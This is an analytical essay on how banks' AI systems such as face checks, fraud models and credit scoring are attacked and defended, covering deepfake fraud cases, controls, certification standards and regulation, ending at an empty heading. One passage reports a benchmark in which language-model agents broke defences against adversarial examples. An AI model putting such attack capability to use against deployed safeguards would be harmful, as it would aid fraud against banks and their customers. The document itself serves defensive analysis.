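Adversarial training can make a model harder to fool, but Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should put their effort elsewhere. The case for looking beyond the model has four steps:

1. Known attackers rarely compute gradients. Simpler tricks work well enough.
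2. Ordinary controls, such as a limit on transfers, can remove the profit from an attack even when it fools the model.
3. Robust training costs money and often accuracy.
4. A company therefore usually gets more protection for its money from ordinary controls.

### What known attackers do

The first step is also the title of a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) partly supports it with a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, who were asked who could access their models and data. Outsiders typically either could query the model and see its answers or had no access at all. Many published attacks assume much more access, such as control of a large share of the training data or a huge number of queries.

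But each of the six kinds of attack studied, including evasion, poisoning and model extraction, was possible against some of the surveyed systems, and some versions need little access. The respondents volunteered through social media and professional networks and came from many industries, so they may not represent banks. The survey also cannot show how often attackers used the access they had.

Some attacks may go unnoticed because a bank records a successful evasion as an ordinary login or payment. Raff and colleagues also cite studies in which most practitioners knew nothing about adversarial machine learning. Customers complain when their money disappears, so large losses from calculated attacks should have come to light by now. However, the bank learns only of the loss from a complaint, and it cannot find out how the thief got in if it did not keep the selfie. The lack of known cases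 is fair evidence that calculated attacks on banks are rare today, but weaker evidence that they will still be rare next year.

Adversarial attacks may be rare partly because they take skill, and AI agents reduce the skill needed. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tested whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples without human help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. Language models have become much better since then, so agents can now do at least this well. An attacker with a good agent would still need access to the bank's model or a close substitute.

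### The accounts at ABN AMRO

In March 2026, prosecutors told an Amsterdam court that a man had opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. According to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), some of the identity documents came from social media and others from people who had answered an advert for a flat with a copy of their ID. The bank's software compared each document with a selfie, and the man got past this check with doctored images of his own face. He denied knowing about the deepfakes.

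In June the court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report, reports that he opened 47 accounts. Criminals used the accounts for, among other things, bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller poses as bank staff.

This attack deceived a model, but nothing in the reports suggests that anyone calculated gradients, so the case fits the claim that attackers use simple tricks. It also shows that such tricks can defeat a bank's face check dozens of times. Training the model on tiny pixel changes might not have helped, because the edits were probably much larger. A detector of edited faces might have caught them. A one-to-many search might also have caught them, since the man started from his own face each time, unless the editing moved the templates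 too far apart.

The fraud came to light only because one application combined a woman's ID with a man's selfie. A more careful fraudster might have continued for longer, which is a reason to suspect that others have gone unnoticed. Official reassurances can also become outdated quickly. In May 2024 the Dutch finance minister wrote in an answer published by the lower house of parliament that a recently reported theft involving face recognition had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

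iProov (2026), a company that sells face checks, describes a similar case in Hong Kong. In April 2025 police arrested eight people over 44 account applications made with 21 stolen identity cards, about 30 of which succeeded. The group had merged their own faces with the photos on the cards. iProov also claims that verification of the kind it recommends would have flagged the selfies at ABN AMRO, but that is a sales argument until someone tests such a product on those images. Vendors' counts of attacks need similar caution. They depend on who the vendor's customers are and what its software flags, and some, like Persona's, count every retry.

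### The transfers from Fideuram

In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and hinted that technical problems prevented Intesa from acting directly. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) describes what followed, based on reporting by the newspaper Corriere della Sera. A caller who sounded like a lawyer the chairman knew personally offered to act as intermediary, and emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details. The chairman then asked the finance director to make the transfers, and about €95 million left the bank, mostly for China and Hong Kong.

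A more robust face or voice recogniser would have made no difference, because the fraudsters used the AI clone of the lawyer's voice to deceive people, not a model. *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (il Giornale, 2026) notes that they did not have to break into any computer system. The fraud may not even have needed AI, since il Giornale lists earlier frauds that took €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont and €5.5 million from the gambling company Sisal, and treats the cloned voice as a step beyond them.

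A call to the chief executive or the lawyer, on a number the bank already had, would probably have exposed the fraud. A transfer limit would have been harder to set, because sums close to €100 million are normal for this kind of deal, according to Il Post.

Fideuram recovered much of the money after its internal controls triggered an alert. A bank in China returned more than €40 million, and authorities seized another €13 million in Portugal. At least €36 million is still missing, probably in cryptocurrency, although La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* puts the loss at €39.5 million. Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026) reports a €38 million provision in the bank's half-year accounts, which would be consistent with either figure.

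The same approach apparently worked elsewhere. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports further cases of €24 million and €2 million. ABN AMRO's *Criminals target the human behind the digital vault* argues that banks' strong security systems are pushing fraudsters towards manipulating people. That may explain the Italian cases, but the 47 accounts at ABN AMRO itself show that fraudsters still attack the systems too.

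### The attacker's sum

An attacker who wants money will go ahead only if the expected profit is positive:

expected profit = q × G − C

Here q is the chance of success, G the gain from a success and C the cost of an attempt. A more robust model lowers q. Other controls can lower q or G, or raise C.

Take an invented bank that lets customers log in with a selfie alone. A thief has a 10% chance of getting into an account that holds $5,000, and each attempt costs $50. The expected profit is 0.10 × $5,000 − $50 = $450. The bank considers five measures:

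- A more robust model halves the thief's chance of getting in.
- A one-day delay on payments to new payees lets 60% of victims notice and cancel.
- A transfer limit allows $500 a day, and victims notice within a day.
- A second factor, such as approval on the customer's phone, forces the thief to trick the customer as well. This works one time in ten and costs another $20 per attempt.
- The bank calls the customer back before any payment above $1,000, so the thief takes exactly $1,000.

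| Measure | Chance of success | Gain | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $5,000 | $50 | $450 |
| More robust model | 5% | $5,000 | $50 | $200 |
| Payment delay | 4% | $5,000 | $50 | $150 |
| Call-back above $1,000 | 10% | $1,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Transfer limit | 10% | $500 | $50 | $0 |
| Second factor | 1% | $5,000 | $70 | −$20 |

The ranking depends on the invented numbers. A model that cut the thief's chance of success to 1% would do as well as the transfer limit. But if the account held $100,000, even that model would leave an expected profit of $950, while the limit would still leave none. Combining the more robust model with the call-back also reduces the thief's expected profit to zero.

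Each control inconveniences honest customers. A delay holds up an urgent payment, and a customer who buys a car has to raise the limit first. Raising the limit must require a separate check, or a thief who is already in the account will raise it too. ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking* advises customers to set a daily limit and use two-factor authentication, which leaves both decisions partly to them. A bank that sets a low limit by default protects people who never read such advice.

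### Attacks that are cheap to repeat

Criminals who automate an attack can profit even when very few attempts succeed. The Dutch police statement *Twee verdachten aangehouden in onderzoek naar nieuwe vorm van bankhelpdeskfraude* (2026) describes a group that used AI to make dozens of voice clips for different banks and scenarios. People who answered the phone heard a warning about suspicious activity on their account, and those who pressed 1 reached a fake bank employee. The fraudsters got victims to scan their bank card with their phone, then emptied the account remotely.

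In the three weeks that police could see the group's servers, about 170 victims lost €380,000, about €2,200 each. If each call cost the group €1, it would profit as long as more than one call in 2,200 succeeded. A transfer limit of €500 would raise the break-even rate to one in 500, which the group might still exceed. A control can therefore make attempts that cost $50 unprofitable without deterring those that cost €1. Asking for the bank card as a second factor would not have stopped this fraud either, because the victims scanned their own cards.

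However, an attack on many people is easier to notice than an attack on one. Dutch banks reported the new fraud to a joint task force in mid-September, and police arrested two suspects on 6 October. Reused voices, devices and receiving accounts can reveal a bulk attack even when each theft looks ordinary.

Ordinary controls also become expensive when a bank applies them to everyone. Suppose customers make 100,000 payments to new payees in a month, and ten of them are thefts of $5,000 each. A call-back costs $4 and stops 90% of the thefts it is used on. Calling about every payment would cost $400,000 and save $45,000. If a fraud model picked the 2,000 riskiest payments and seven of the thefts were among them, the calls would cost $8,000 and save $31,500.

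But a thief who can make a payment look ordinary to that model will never trigger a call. This seriously weakens the argument for looking beyond the model, because many outside controls rely on a model to decide when they apply. Delays and limits that apply to every customer do not have this problem.

### What robustness costs

Raff and colleagues estimate when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through robust training. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on others. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even at

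z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points.

Errors rarely cost the same, however. A lender that approves the wrong loan by accident can often recover some of the money, while a fraudster may have moved it out of reach. If an error on an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even point becomes

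z = r × A × p / (1 − p + r × p)

With r = 10, the robust model can lose 8.7 points and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that such differences can justify robust training, and they think fraud models are more likely to be attacked than models used only inside a company. Their advice to most companies is therefore less persuasive for banks.

But their assumption about the robust model is generous. The hardened face recogniser described earlier still failed to match about half of genuine pairs under the strongest edits. If robust training stopped only half of the attacks in the equal-cost example, the acceptable loss of accuracy would fall from 0.95 to about 0.5 points. Many proposed defences have also failed completely once researchers adapted their attacks to them.

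Robust models also cost more to train. Raff and colleagues write that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and a company that retrains every quarter pays for it each time. Suppose robust training adds $100,000 to the cost of a model and lowers accuracy by half a point, and every error costs $1,000. Under their original assumptions, the robust model saves (0.0095 − 0.005) × $1,000 = $4.50 per decision, so it pays for itself after about 22,000 decisions. A large bank might make that many decisions in a day, but a small lender might not make that many before the next retraining. The company also needs people who can do the work. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to it.

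Simplifying a model can make it more robust without adversarial training. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 versions of a neural network that detects intrusions into computer networks. A network with few layers and a reduced set of inputs withstood attacks better than deeper networks with adversarial training, and took less time to train. They used only three attacks, all gradient-based, and did not study banks, but a lender could easily test whether a simpler model resists attacks better.

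The case for ordinary controls is strongest when a bank can delay, limit or reverse a decision. A robust model matters more when the software's decision takes effect immediately or determines which customers the bank checks further.

### Replacing the face with a key

Customers can keep a cryptographic key secret and, unlike a face, replace it if it is stolen. Keys used for logins are often called passkeys. The customer's phone creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the bank. At each login, as in attestation, the phone uses the private key to sign a random number from the bank, and the bank checks the signature with the public key.

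In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The bank sends the number 5. The phone calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides it by 33 and returns the remainder, 14. The bank calculates 14³ = 2,744, divides that by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, the number it sent. Real keys are so large that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

Unlike a face match, this check has no similarity threshold. A signature that is almost right still fails, so an attacker has no score to raise step by step. A thief who steals the bank's database gets only public keys, which are useless for logging in. Passkeys also tie each signature to the bank's real web address, so a fake website cannot collect one and use it to log in at the bank.

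The phone usually requires a face, fingerprint or PIN before it signs, so biometrics are still used. But a thief also needs the phone, or malware that controls it, so attacking thousands of accounts remotely is much harder. For logins, NIST already allows a biometric only in combination with a physical device. There is a strong case against accepting a face or voice alone wherever the customer already has a key.

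Someone opening a first account has no key that the bank knows. A passport chip can fill part of this gap, because it contains data signed by the issuing state, and many chips can also prove that they are not copies. The reports on the ABN AMRO case describe copies of documents, which have no chip, so requiring a chip reading would probably have stopped much of that fraud. The requirement would also exclude applicants whose phone or document does not support it, and a thief with a stolen passport would still only have to pass the face match.

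A key also does not protect people who are tricked into approving a payment. At Fideuram, it would have correctly confirmed that the finance director was making the transfers.

### Lost keys

If 2% of a bank's million customers lose their key each year, 20,000 people need another way into their accounts. If the bank lets them back in with a selfie, a thief can claim to have lost a key and attack the selfie check instead. In the earlier example, the thief's chance of success returns to 10% and the expected profit to $450, so the key has added no protection.

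The bank can ask customers to register a second key in advance, but many will not bother. Some phone makers copy keys to the customer's online account, which makes a lost phone easy to replace, but anyone who takes over that account may also get the keys. Customers can keep a recovery code on paper, but they may lose it or read it out to someone posing as a bank employee. A branch visit is harder to fake remotely, but an online bank may have no branches, and some customers cannot travel.

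A waiting period gives the real customer time to object. If the bank sends a warning to the old phone and the home address, then waits three days, and four out of five victims respond in time, the thief's expected profit falls to 0.10 × 0.20 × $5,000 − $50 = $50. Adding a $500 limit on the recovered account until a further check reduces it to −$40. The 20,000 honest customers must also wait, including those who have just had their phone and wallet stolen and urgently need money.

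## Tests and certificates for identity checks

A customer who opens a first account or has lost a key may have only a face and a document to show, so the bank needs to know how often its software accepts a fake. Measuring this requires volunteers, a stock of fakes and people who know how to attack the software. Many banks may prefer to rely on a certificate from a laboratory or auditor confirming that the product met a published standard.

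A certificate covers one version of the product, with the settings and attacks that the laboratory used. It does not cover a later update, and it may no longer hold if the bank loosens the threshold because customers complain. It also does not cover the rest of the identity check. An impostor who puts their own portrait on a forged licence will pass a certified liveness check, because their face is real.

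### Standards for presentation and injection attacks

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers attacks on the sensor, such as holding up a photo or screen or wearing a mask. Part 3 covers how to test liveness detection and report the results. Commercial laboratories carry out the tests. The standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or certification scheme requires it.

*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is usually known as CEN/TS 18099 and covers attacks that inject data behind the sensor. National editions carry later dates, such as 2025 in Slovenia. It excludes presentation attacks, so a bank needs tests for both kinds of attack. It also excludes cryptographic mechanisms, such as the protected hardware that signs a phone's attestation. CEN approved it provisionally for three years, and it too is voluntary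 by itself.

CEN/TS 18099 is the only formal specification in use for injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027. A separate standard for testing deepfake detection is at an early stage.

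The first draft of the successor, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), has three levels of test:

| Level | Kinds of fake | Ways to inject them | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | 2–3, or the developer's own declaration |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 |

A basic result can therefore be based entirely on the developer's own claims. At the two higher levels, the laboratory measures how often the product rejects genuine users, then tries the attacks. An attack succeeds if it gets through once and the laboratory can repeat it.

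The laboratory then scores the attack's difficulty, using factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it required. A score of 30 to 39 makes the attack "substantial", and 40 or more makes it "high". If an attack that scores 42 defeats a product in a substantial-level test, the result does not count and the product can still pass.

Some rule of this kind is necessary, because no product would pass if it had to withstand an attacker with unlimited time and money. Carta (2025), who edited CEN/TS 18099 and directs a laboratory that sells such tests, acknowledges in *Injection attack* that no system is invulnerable. But the rule lets a product pass even when the laboratory knows how to defeat it, and under the draft the developer decides whether to publish the report. A bank should ask for the full report, including any successful attacks that scored too high to count against the product.

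### Standards for the whole identity check

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard TS 119 461 covers the whole process of remote identification. To check a physical document remotely, a provider must film it live rather than rely on a still photo. The provider must verify at least three security features, two of which must change with the viewing angle, as a hologram does. It must also guard against injected video and detect AI-generated documents.

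Rantahalvari and colleagues note that the standard requires independent testing of the face check against CEN/TS 18099. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that Extended, the stricter of ETSI's two levels, requires a high-level certificate for injection attacks and an equivalent one for presentation attacks.

The laboratory's report is only one part of the audit. According to *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?* by LSTI, a certification company, the provider commissions this report itself. LSTI then audits the provider's staff procedures and records, and issues a two-year attestation, with a check every year.

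*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes ETSI's document the reference standard for qualified trust service providers from 19 August 2027. These companies issue electronic certificates with a special legal status, for example for signing contracts. An accredited laboratory or national authority must test their remote document checks by that date and every two years afterwards. Companies with fully automated checks must set targets for false acceptances and false rejections, but the regulation does not specify the numbers. It does not cover account opening at ordinary banks, though a bank can require its supplier to comply.

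NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, revised in 2025, set numerical requirements, such as a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. They apply to US government services, but banks can adopt them voluntarily. The revision also refers to CEN/TS 18099, according to iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with fakes and the product stops them all. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of 150 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. The largest p that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

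(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02.

The laboratory can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of such attacks succeed. That could still be a serious problem, since an attacker with a 2% chance of success could expect 20 successes from 1,000 attempts. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the laboratory would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the laboratory showed each of 15 masks ten times, and the product reacted to each mask the same way every time, the test contained only 15 independent attempts. The limit would then be about 18%.

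Injection tests under the ISO/IEC draft are instead meant to find a repeatable way in, which does not require many attempts with each kind of fake. This is a good way to find weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how often attacks succeed. iProov reports that its product blocked every injection attempt during 40 days of independent testing and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. Calculating a limit like the 2% above would require the number of attempts, not just the length of the testing.

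A developer who can repeat a test in private can also make a weak product look better. A product that accepts 1% of the laboratory's fakes has a 22% chance of stopping all 150 fakes in a test. If the developer pays for three such tests and shows customers only the best result, the chance of a perfect score rises to 53%. Publishing every result would remove this advantage.

### Why a test ages

Even the 2% limit applies only to attacks like those the laboratory tried. Suppose the product stops every mask and screen but accepts half the videos from a new face-swap program. If 5% of attacks use that program, 2.5% of all attacks succeed. Once the other attackers hear about it and switch, half succeed, although the product and its certificate have not changed.

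NIST's tests of morph detectors showed that a detector can catch nearly every fake made with familiar software and miss most fakes made with other software. For this reason, NIST also tests deepfake detectors trained on older methods against images made with both older and newer methods.

A known attack can also become easier. An attack may score 42 because it takes an expert several weeks. If someone later sells software that automates most of the work, the score might drop to 32, and a product that passed at the substantial level would now fail. David Yambay of the testing company iBeta considers it an advantage of the scoring method that scores can change with technology while the standard stays the same. But a bank benefits only when the laboratory repeats the test, and under ETSI's standard that may not happen for two years.

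Experts at the European Association for Biometrics are discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would have to try. A common list would make certificates easier to compare, but it would also let developers prepare for exactly those methods. The ISO/IEC draft partly addresses this problem by requiring laboratories, at the two higher levels, to include some fakes and injection methods that are not in the agreed description of the threats. The best approach is probably to combine a public minimum list, for comparison, with unlisted attacks that test whether the product can cope with other methods.

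### The US government's trials

The US Department of Homeland Security tests many companies' products in the same way, so their results can be compared directly. Its 2025 series had three phases: matching selfies with document portraits, checking documents, and detecting presentation attacks (Biometric Update, *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*). For the document tests, the department uses genuine and counterfeit IDs photographed with smartphones and measures the error rates independently, according to *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026).

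Such comparisons are useful because a list of certified products would not have shown how much the results described earlier differed between products.

In September 2026 the department extended the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Companies can apply in stages for tests of document checks, selfie matching and attack detection, and there is also a programme for sharing deepfake data. The wider tests should make the results more relevant to current fraud, but a bank will still need to know whether the testers showed the deepfakes to a camera or injected them. Applying is also voluntary, and companies with weak products have good reason not to apply.

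### Ping An's 96%

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, runs a sandbox where they can try out generative AI with its guidance. Ping An Digital Bank used it to test software that looks for forged or synthetic faces in customers' selfies. In an October 2026 press release, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026), the bank announced "a detection accuracy of over 96%". *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) reports that HSBC tested fraud defences in the same sandbox.

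Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are correct, so it doesn't distinguish between accepting a fake and rejecting a genuine customer. In a test with 500 genuine selfies and 500 fakes, a product with 96% accuracy makes 40 mistakes, which could all be accepted fakes or all be rejected customers. If only 4% of the selfies were fake, a program that accepted everything would also score 96%. In the motion study described earlier, Rantahalvari and colleagues report that one detector rejected no genuine users but accepted 43.8% of the simulated attacks.

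The mix of genuine and fake selfies also matters in real use. The software came from OneConnect, which belongs to the same group as the bank. 千龙网's *金融壹账通携手平安数字银行完成香港金管局GenA.I.沙盒测试，以“AI对抗AI”提升反深度伪造能力* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese news site, reports that the platform has a detection rate above 99% and blocked more than 20,000 attacks in over 90 million uses in mainland China, or roughly one in 4,500. At that rate, a product that caught every fake but rejected 8% of genuine users would turn away about 360 genuine users for each attack it stopped.

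A single figure also doesn't show which fakes the test used or whether anyone adapted them to defeat the software. Adapted attacks can be far more successful, as the tests of hardened face recognisers showed. If Ping An's test used a fixed collection of fakes, its result is weak evidence of how well the software would stop an attacker who learns from each refusal.

The software may still be good, and the trial may still have been worthwhile, since a sandbox is meant to help banks learn and does not have to produce a certificate. But a supervisor could easily make such trials more informative by asking each bank to publish both error rates, with the number and kinds of fakes. The next Hong Kong round would be a good opportunity, since it includes 30 financial institutions and 36 projects, some of them against fraud (Cheng, 2026, *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*).

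### The case for compulsory tests

A bank cannot tell from a product demonstration how many fakes the software will accept, and the seller benefits from favourable figures. The wide spread in the US results suggests that competition alone has not removed the weak products. Compulsory testing would at least prevent a bank from unknowingly using one. The case for it is strongest in account opening and recovery, where a key may not be available.

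Even an outside laboratory has a reason to please the developer if the developer chooses it, pays for the test and controls the report. To make tests more independent, a supervisor could assign the laboratories and publish the results, and the companies that sell identity checks could share the costs.

Testing would cost small suppliers more per check. If a laboratory charged $1,500 a day, a 25-day test would cost $37,500. That would add about 0.04 cents per check for a supplier that makes 100 million checks over two years, but 37.5 cents for one that makes 100,000. Preparing for the test and fixing any problems found would add to the bill. A public subsidy for a small supplier's first test might cost less than losing that supplier as a competitor.

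Strict requirements could also leave very few suppliers. iProov says its product is the only one with both a high-level certificate under CEN/TS 18099 and the top level from another testing company, Ingenium. If every bank demanded both, iProov would be the only eligible supplier until another company earned them. Fewer suppliers would also make attacks more rewarding, because a fake that worked against one product would work at many banks.

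Requiring companies to repeat the full test after every update would be even harder on small ones and would delay urgent repairs. A short test after each update, with a full one every year or two, would be more practical. The short test should include the attack that the update was meant to stop.

ETSI advises providers not to publish which security features of a document they check, and to vary some of the features they check at random. A forger who knew that a provider checked only three features could ignore the rest. But experts at the European Association for Biometrics expect that suppliers will have to disclose more about their security methods.

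These aims are compatible if the public report gives error rates for broad types of attack but leaves out how each attack worked. Even broad rates can help attackers, who will prefer silicone masks to photos if the product accepts masks more often. The supplier could have a few months to fix a serious weakness before publication. Permanent secrecy protects less than it seems to, because criminals can open accounts and test fakes themselves, while the banks that buy the product don't learn its weaknesses.

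A supplier can pass an attack test more easily by rejecting more people, so a compulsory test needs to limit both the attacks accepted and the genuine applicants rejected. The ISO/IEC draft gives 15% as an example of a false rejection rate that is too high to pass. This example is very lenient, because a bank with a million genuine applicants would reject 150,000 of them at that rate, compared with 30,000 at the 3% benchmark that Howard and colleagues used.

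An average error rate can also hide large differences between demographic groups. NIST's 2019 study of face recognition found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false rejection rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. Recognisers have improved since then, but one overall rate is not enough, because a group with a high false match rate is easier to impersonate, even if its members notice nothing unusual when they log in.

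Liveness checks need a separate comparison because they use different software. Suppose a laboratory tests a liveness check on 270 people under 70 and 30 older people, and the check rejects three of the younger group and four of the older. The overall rejection rate is 2.3%, which meets the 3% benchmark, but the rate for older people is 13%. Even if the check had rejected none of the 30, its true rejection rate for older people could be as high as 9.5%, by the same calculation as for the 150 attacks.

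To show with 95% confidence that a product rejects fewer than 1% of a group, a laboratory must test about 300 people from that group, and the product must accept all of them. Six groups would require 1,800 volunteers, which would make the test much more expensive. Public trials could spread that cost by recruiting the volunteers once and running many products on the same recordings. This would work for passive checks, but active checks require each volunteer to respond to the product itself.

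## What laws and supervisors require of banks that use AI

A bank has to meet a testing standard only if a law, a supervisor or a contract requires it. In the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Marcus Comiter proposed that regulators set up "AI security compliance" programmes to protect against adversarial attacks. Comiter argued that these attacks exploit inherent limits of machine learning, so developers cannot patch them like ordinary software bugs. Under the programmes, an organisation would assess how attackers might reach an AI system before deploying it, change its computer systems to make attacks harder, and plan how to respond if one succeeded. The programmes would be compulsory for government systems and for private uses where an attack could seriously harm society, but optional for less risky uses, to avoid slowing innovation.

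Comiter modelled the proposal on the payment card industry's security programme (PCI). Card networks impose PCI's rules by contract on businesses that handle card data, whereas Comiter wanted regulators to run the AI programmes. The five areas Comiter considered most urgent included the military, law enforcement and content filters, but not banking.

Banks now face many documents about AI, which differ greatly in force:

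- **Binding law** allows an authority or court to penalise a bank that breaks it.
- **A supervisory expectation** describes what the agency that inspects a bank considers sound practice. Departing from it is not illegal in itself, but examiners may criticise the bank and press it to change.
- **A voluntary framework** offers advice that a bank can ignore, unless a contract or supervisor requires it.

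### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must include protection against poisoned training data, tampered components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements cover most of the attacks described in earlier sections, but Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail.

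Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. For a bank, the results are uneven:

| System | Status under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk |
| Credit scoring of companies | Not listed |
| Detection of financial fraud | Exempted from the credit-scoring entry |
| One-to-one identity verification | Exempted from the biometrics entry |
| Trading agents | Not listed |

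The Act is less clear about the one-to-many search for duplicate accounts. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which the Act defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. An applicant who takes a selfie is actively involved, so the search probably falls outside the definition.

Article 15 therefore covers the credit model but not the face check or the fraud model, although the man who opened dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO defeated a face check. Lawmakers chose the high-risk uses mainly by how badly a system could harm the people it judges. A wrongly refused loan can do serious harm, while someone who fails a face match can usually try again. That criterion is reasonable for a law about people's rights, but it poorly predicts which systems criminals will attack.

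One argument for the exemptions is that high-risk systems need extensive documentation, while a bank may have to update a fraud model within days of seeing a new fraud tactic. But the EU could have exempted these systems from the documentation requirements and still applied the part of Article 15 on attacks.

Even for credit scoring, the scope of the duty is uncertain. Anna, the invented borrower who forged a payslip, gave the lender a false number without exploiting any weakness in the model. Trying many combinations of answers to find one that wins approval fits Article 15 better. It is unclear whether a lender must also design its model to resist Ben, who briefly moved his card debt to his brother and reported accurate figures.

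The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, so a bank that builds its own credit model is the provider. A bank that buys one must mainly follow the instructions, monitor the system and arrange human oversight. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, without an outside laboratory. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

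These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, partly because the technical standards were not ready. A system in use before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep an older model outside Article 15 for years, especially if routine retraining does not count as a significant change.

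### What DORA adds

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Its binding rules cover information technology in general, including the face checks and fraud models that the AI Act leaves out. Most firms must manage their technology risks, control their suppliers by contract and test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. Small firms have simpler duties. Authorities also select some firms for threat-led penetration tests, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attacks on live systems.

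DORA has no specific provision on adversarial examples or poisoned training data. A tester who looks for stolen passwords and unpatched servers may find nothing wrong with a system that accepts an injected face swap, because the software is working as designed. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* quotes a 2022 warning from the US research organisation MITRE that AI-based attacks often "fall through the cracks between current cybersecurity and risk frameworks".

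A bank can close this gap by including such attacks in its DORA tests. But testing a cloned face on a live system would require a consenting customer, and a poisoning test could damage a model the bank is using. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, suggests in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that threat-led tests might include AI scenarios in future, once people better understand the ethical, legal and practical issues.

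### US guidance on model risk

In the United States, the binding rules that apply to these systems are mostly general. For example, banks must have procedures for verifying who their customers are, whatever technology they use. Three agencies give more specific advice: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

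The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how a bank should manage a model throughout its life. Developers state the model's purpose and test it, for example on data from a later period. Validators then examine its design and compare its output with real outcomes, usually before first use. Afterwards, the bank monitors whether performance declines. Experts with enough independence and influence should be able to challenge the model and get it changed. The same principles apply to models bought from a supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code and training data secret.

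The guidance does not mention attackers, and a bank that followed it carefully could still miss an attack. In the earlier example of unreported game-credit fraud, a model that predicted a 3% fraud rate would match the bank's records, even though the true rate was 8%.

Testing on past fraud has a similar limit. Lunghi and colleagues' two detectors caught ordinary fraud about equally well but differed widely under attack. Validators would notice such a difference only if they tested detectors against an attack that adapts to refusals. The guidance allows such a test but does not call for one.

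The guidance is also unusually weak for a supervisory document. Banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for failing to comply, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

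### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

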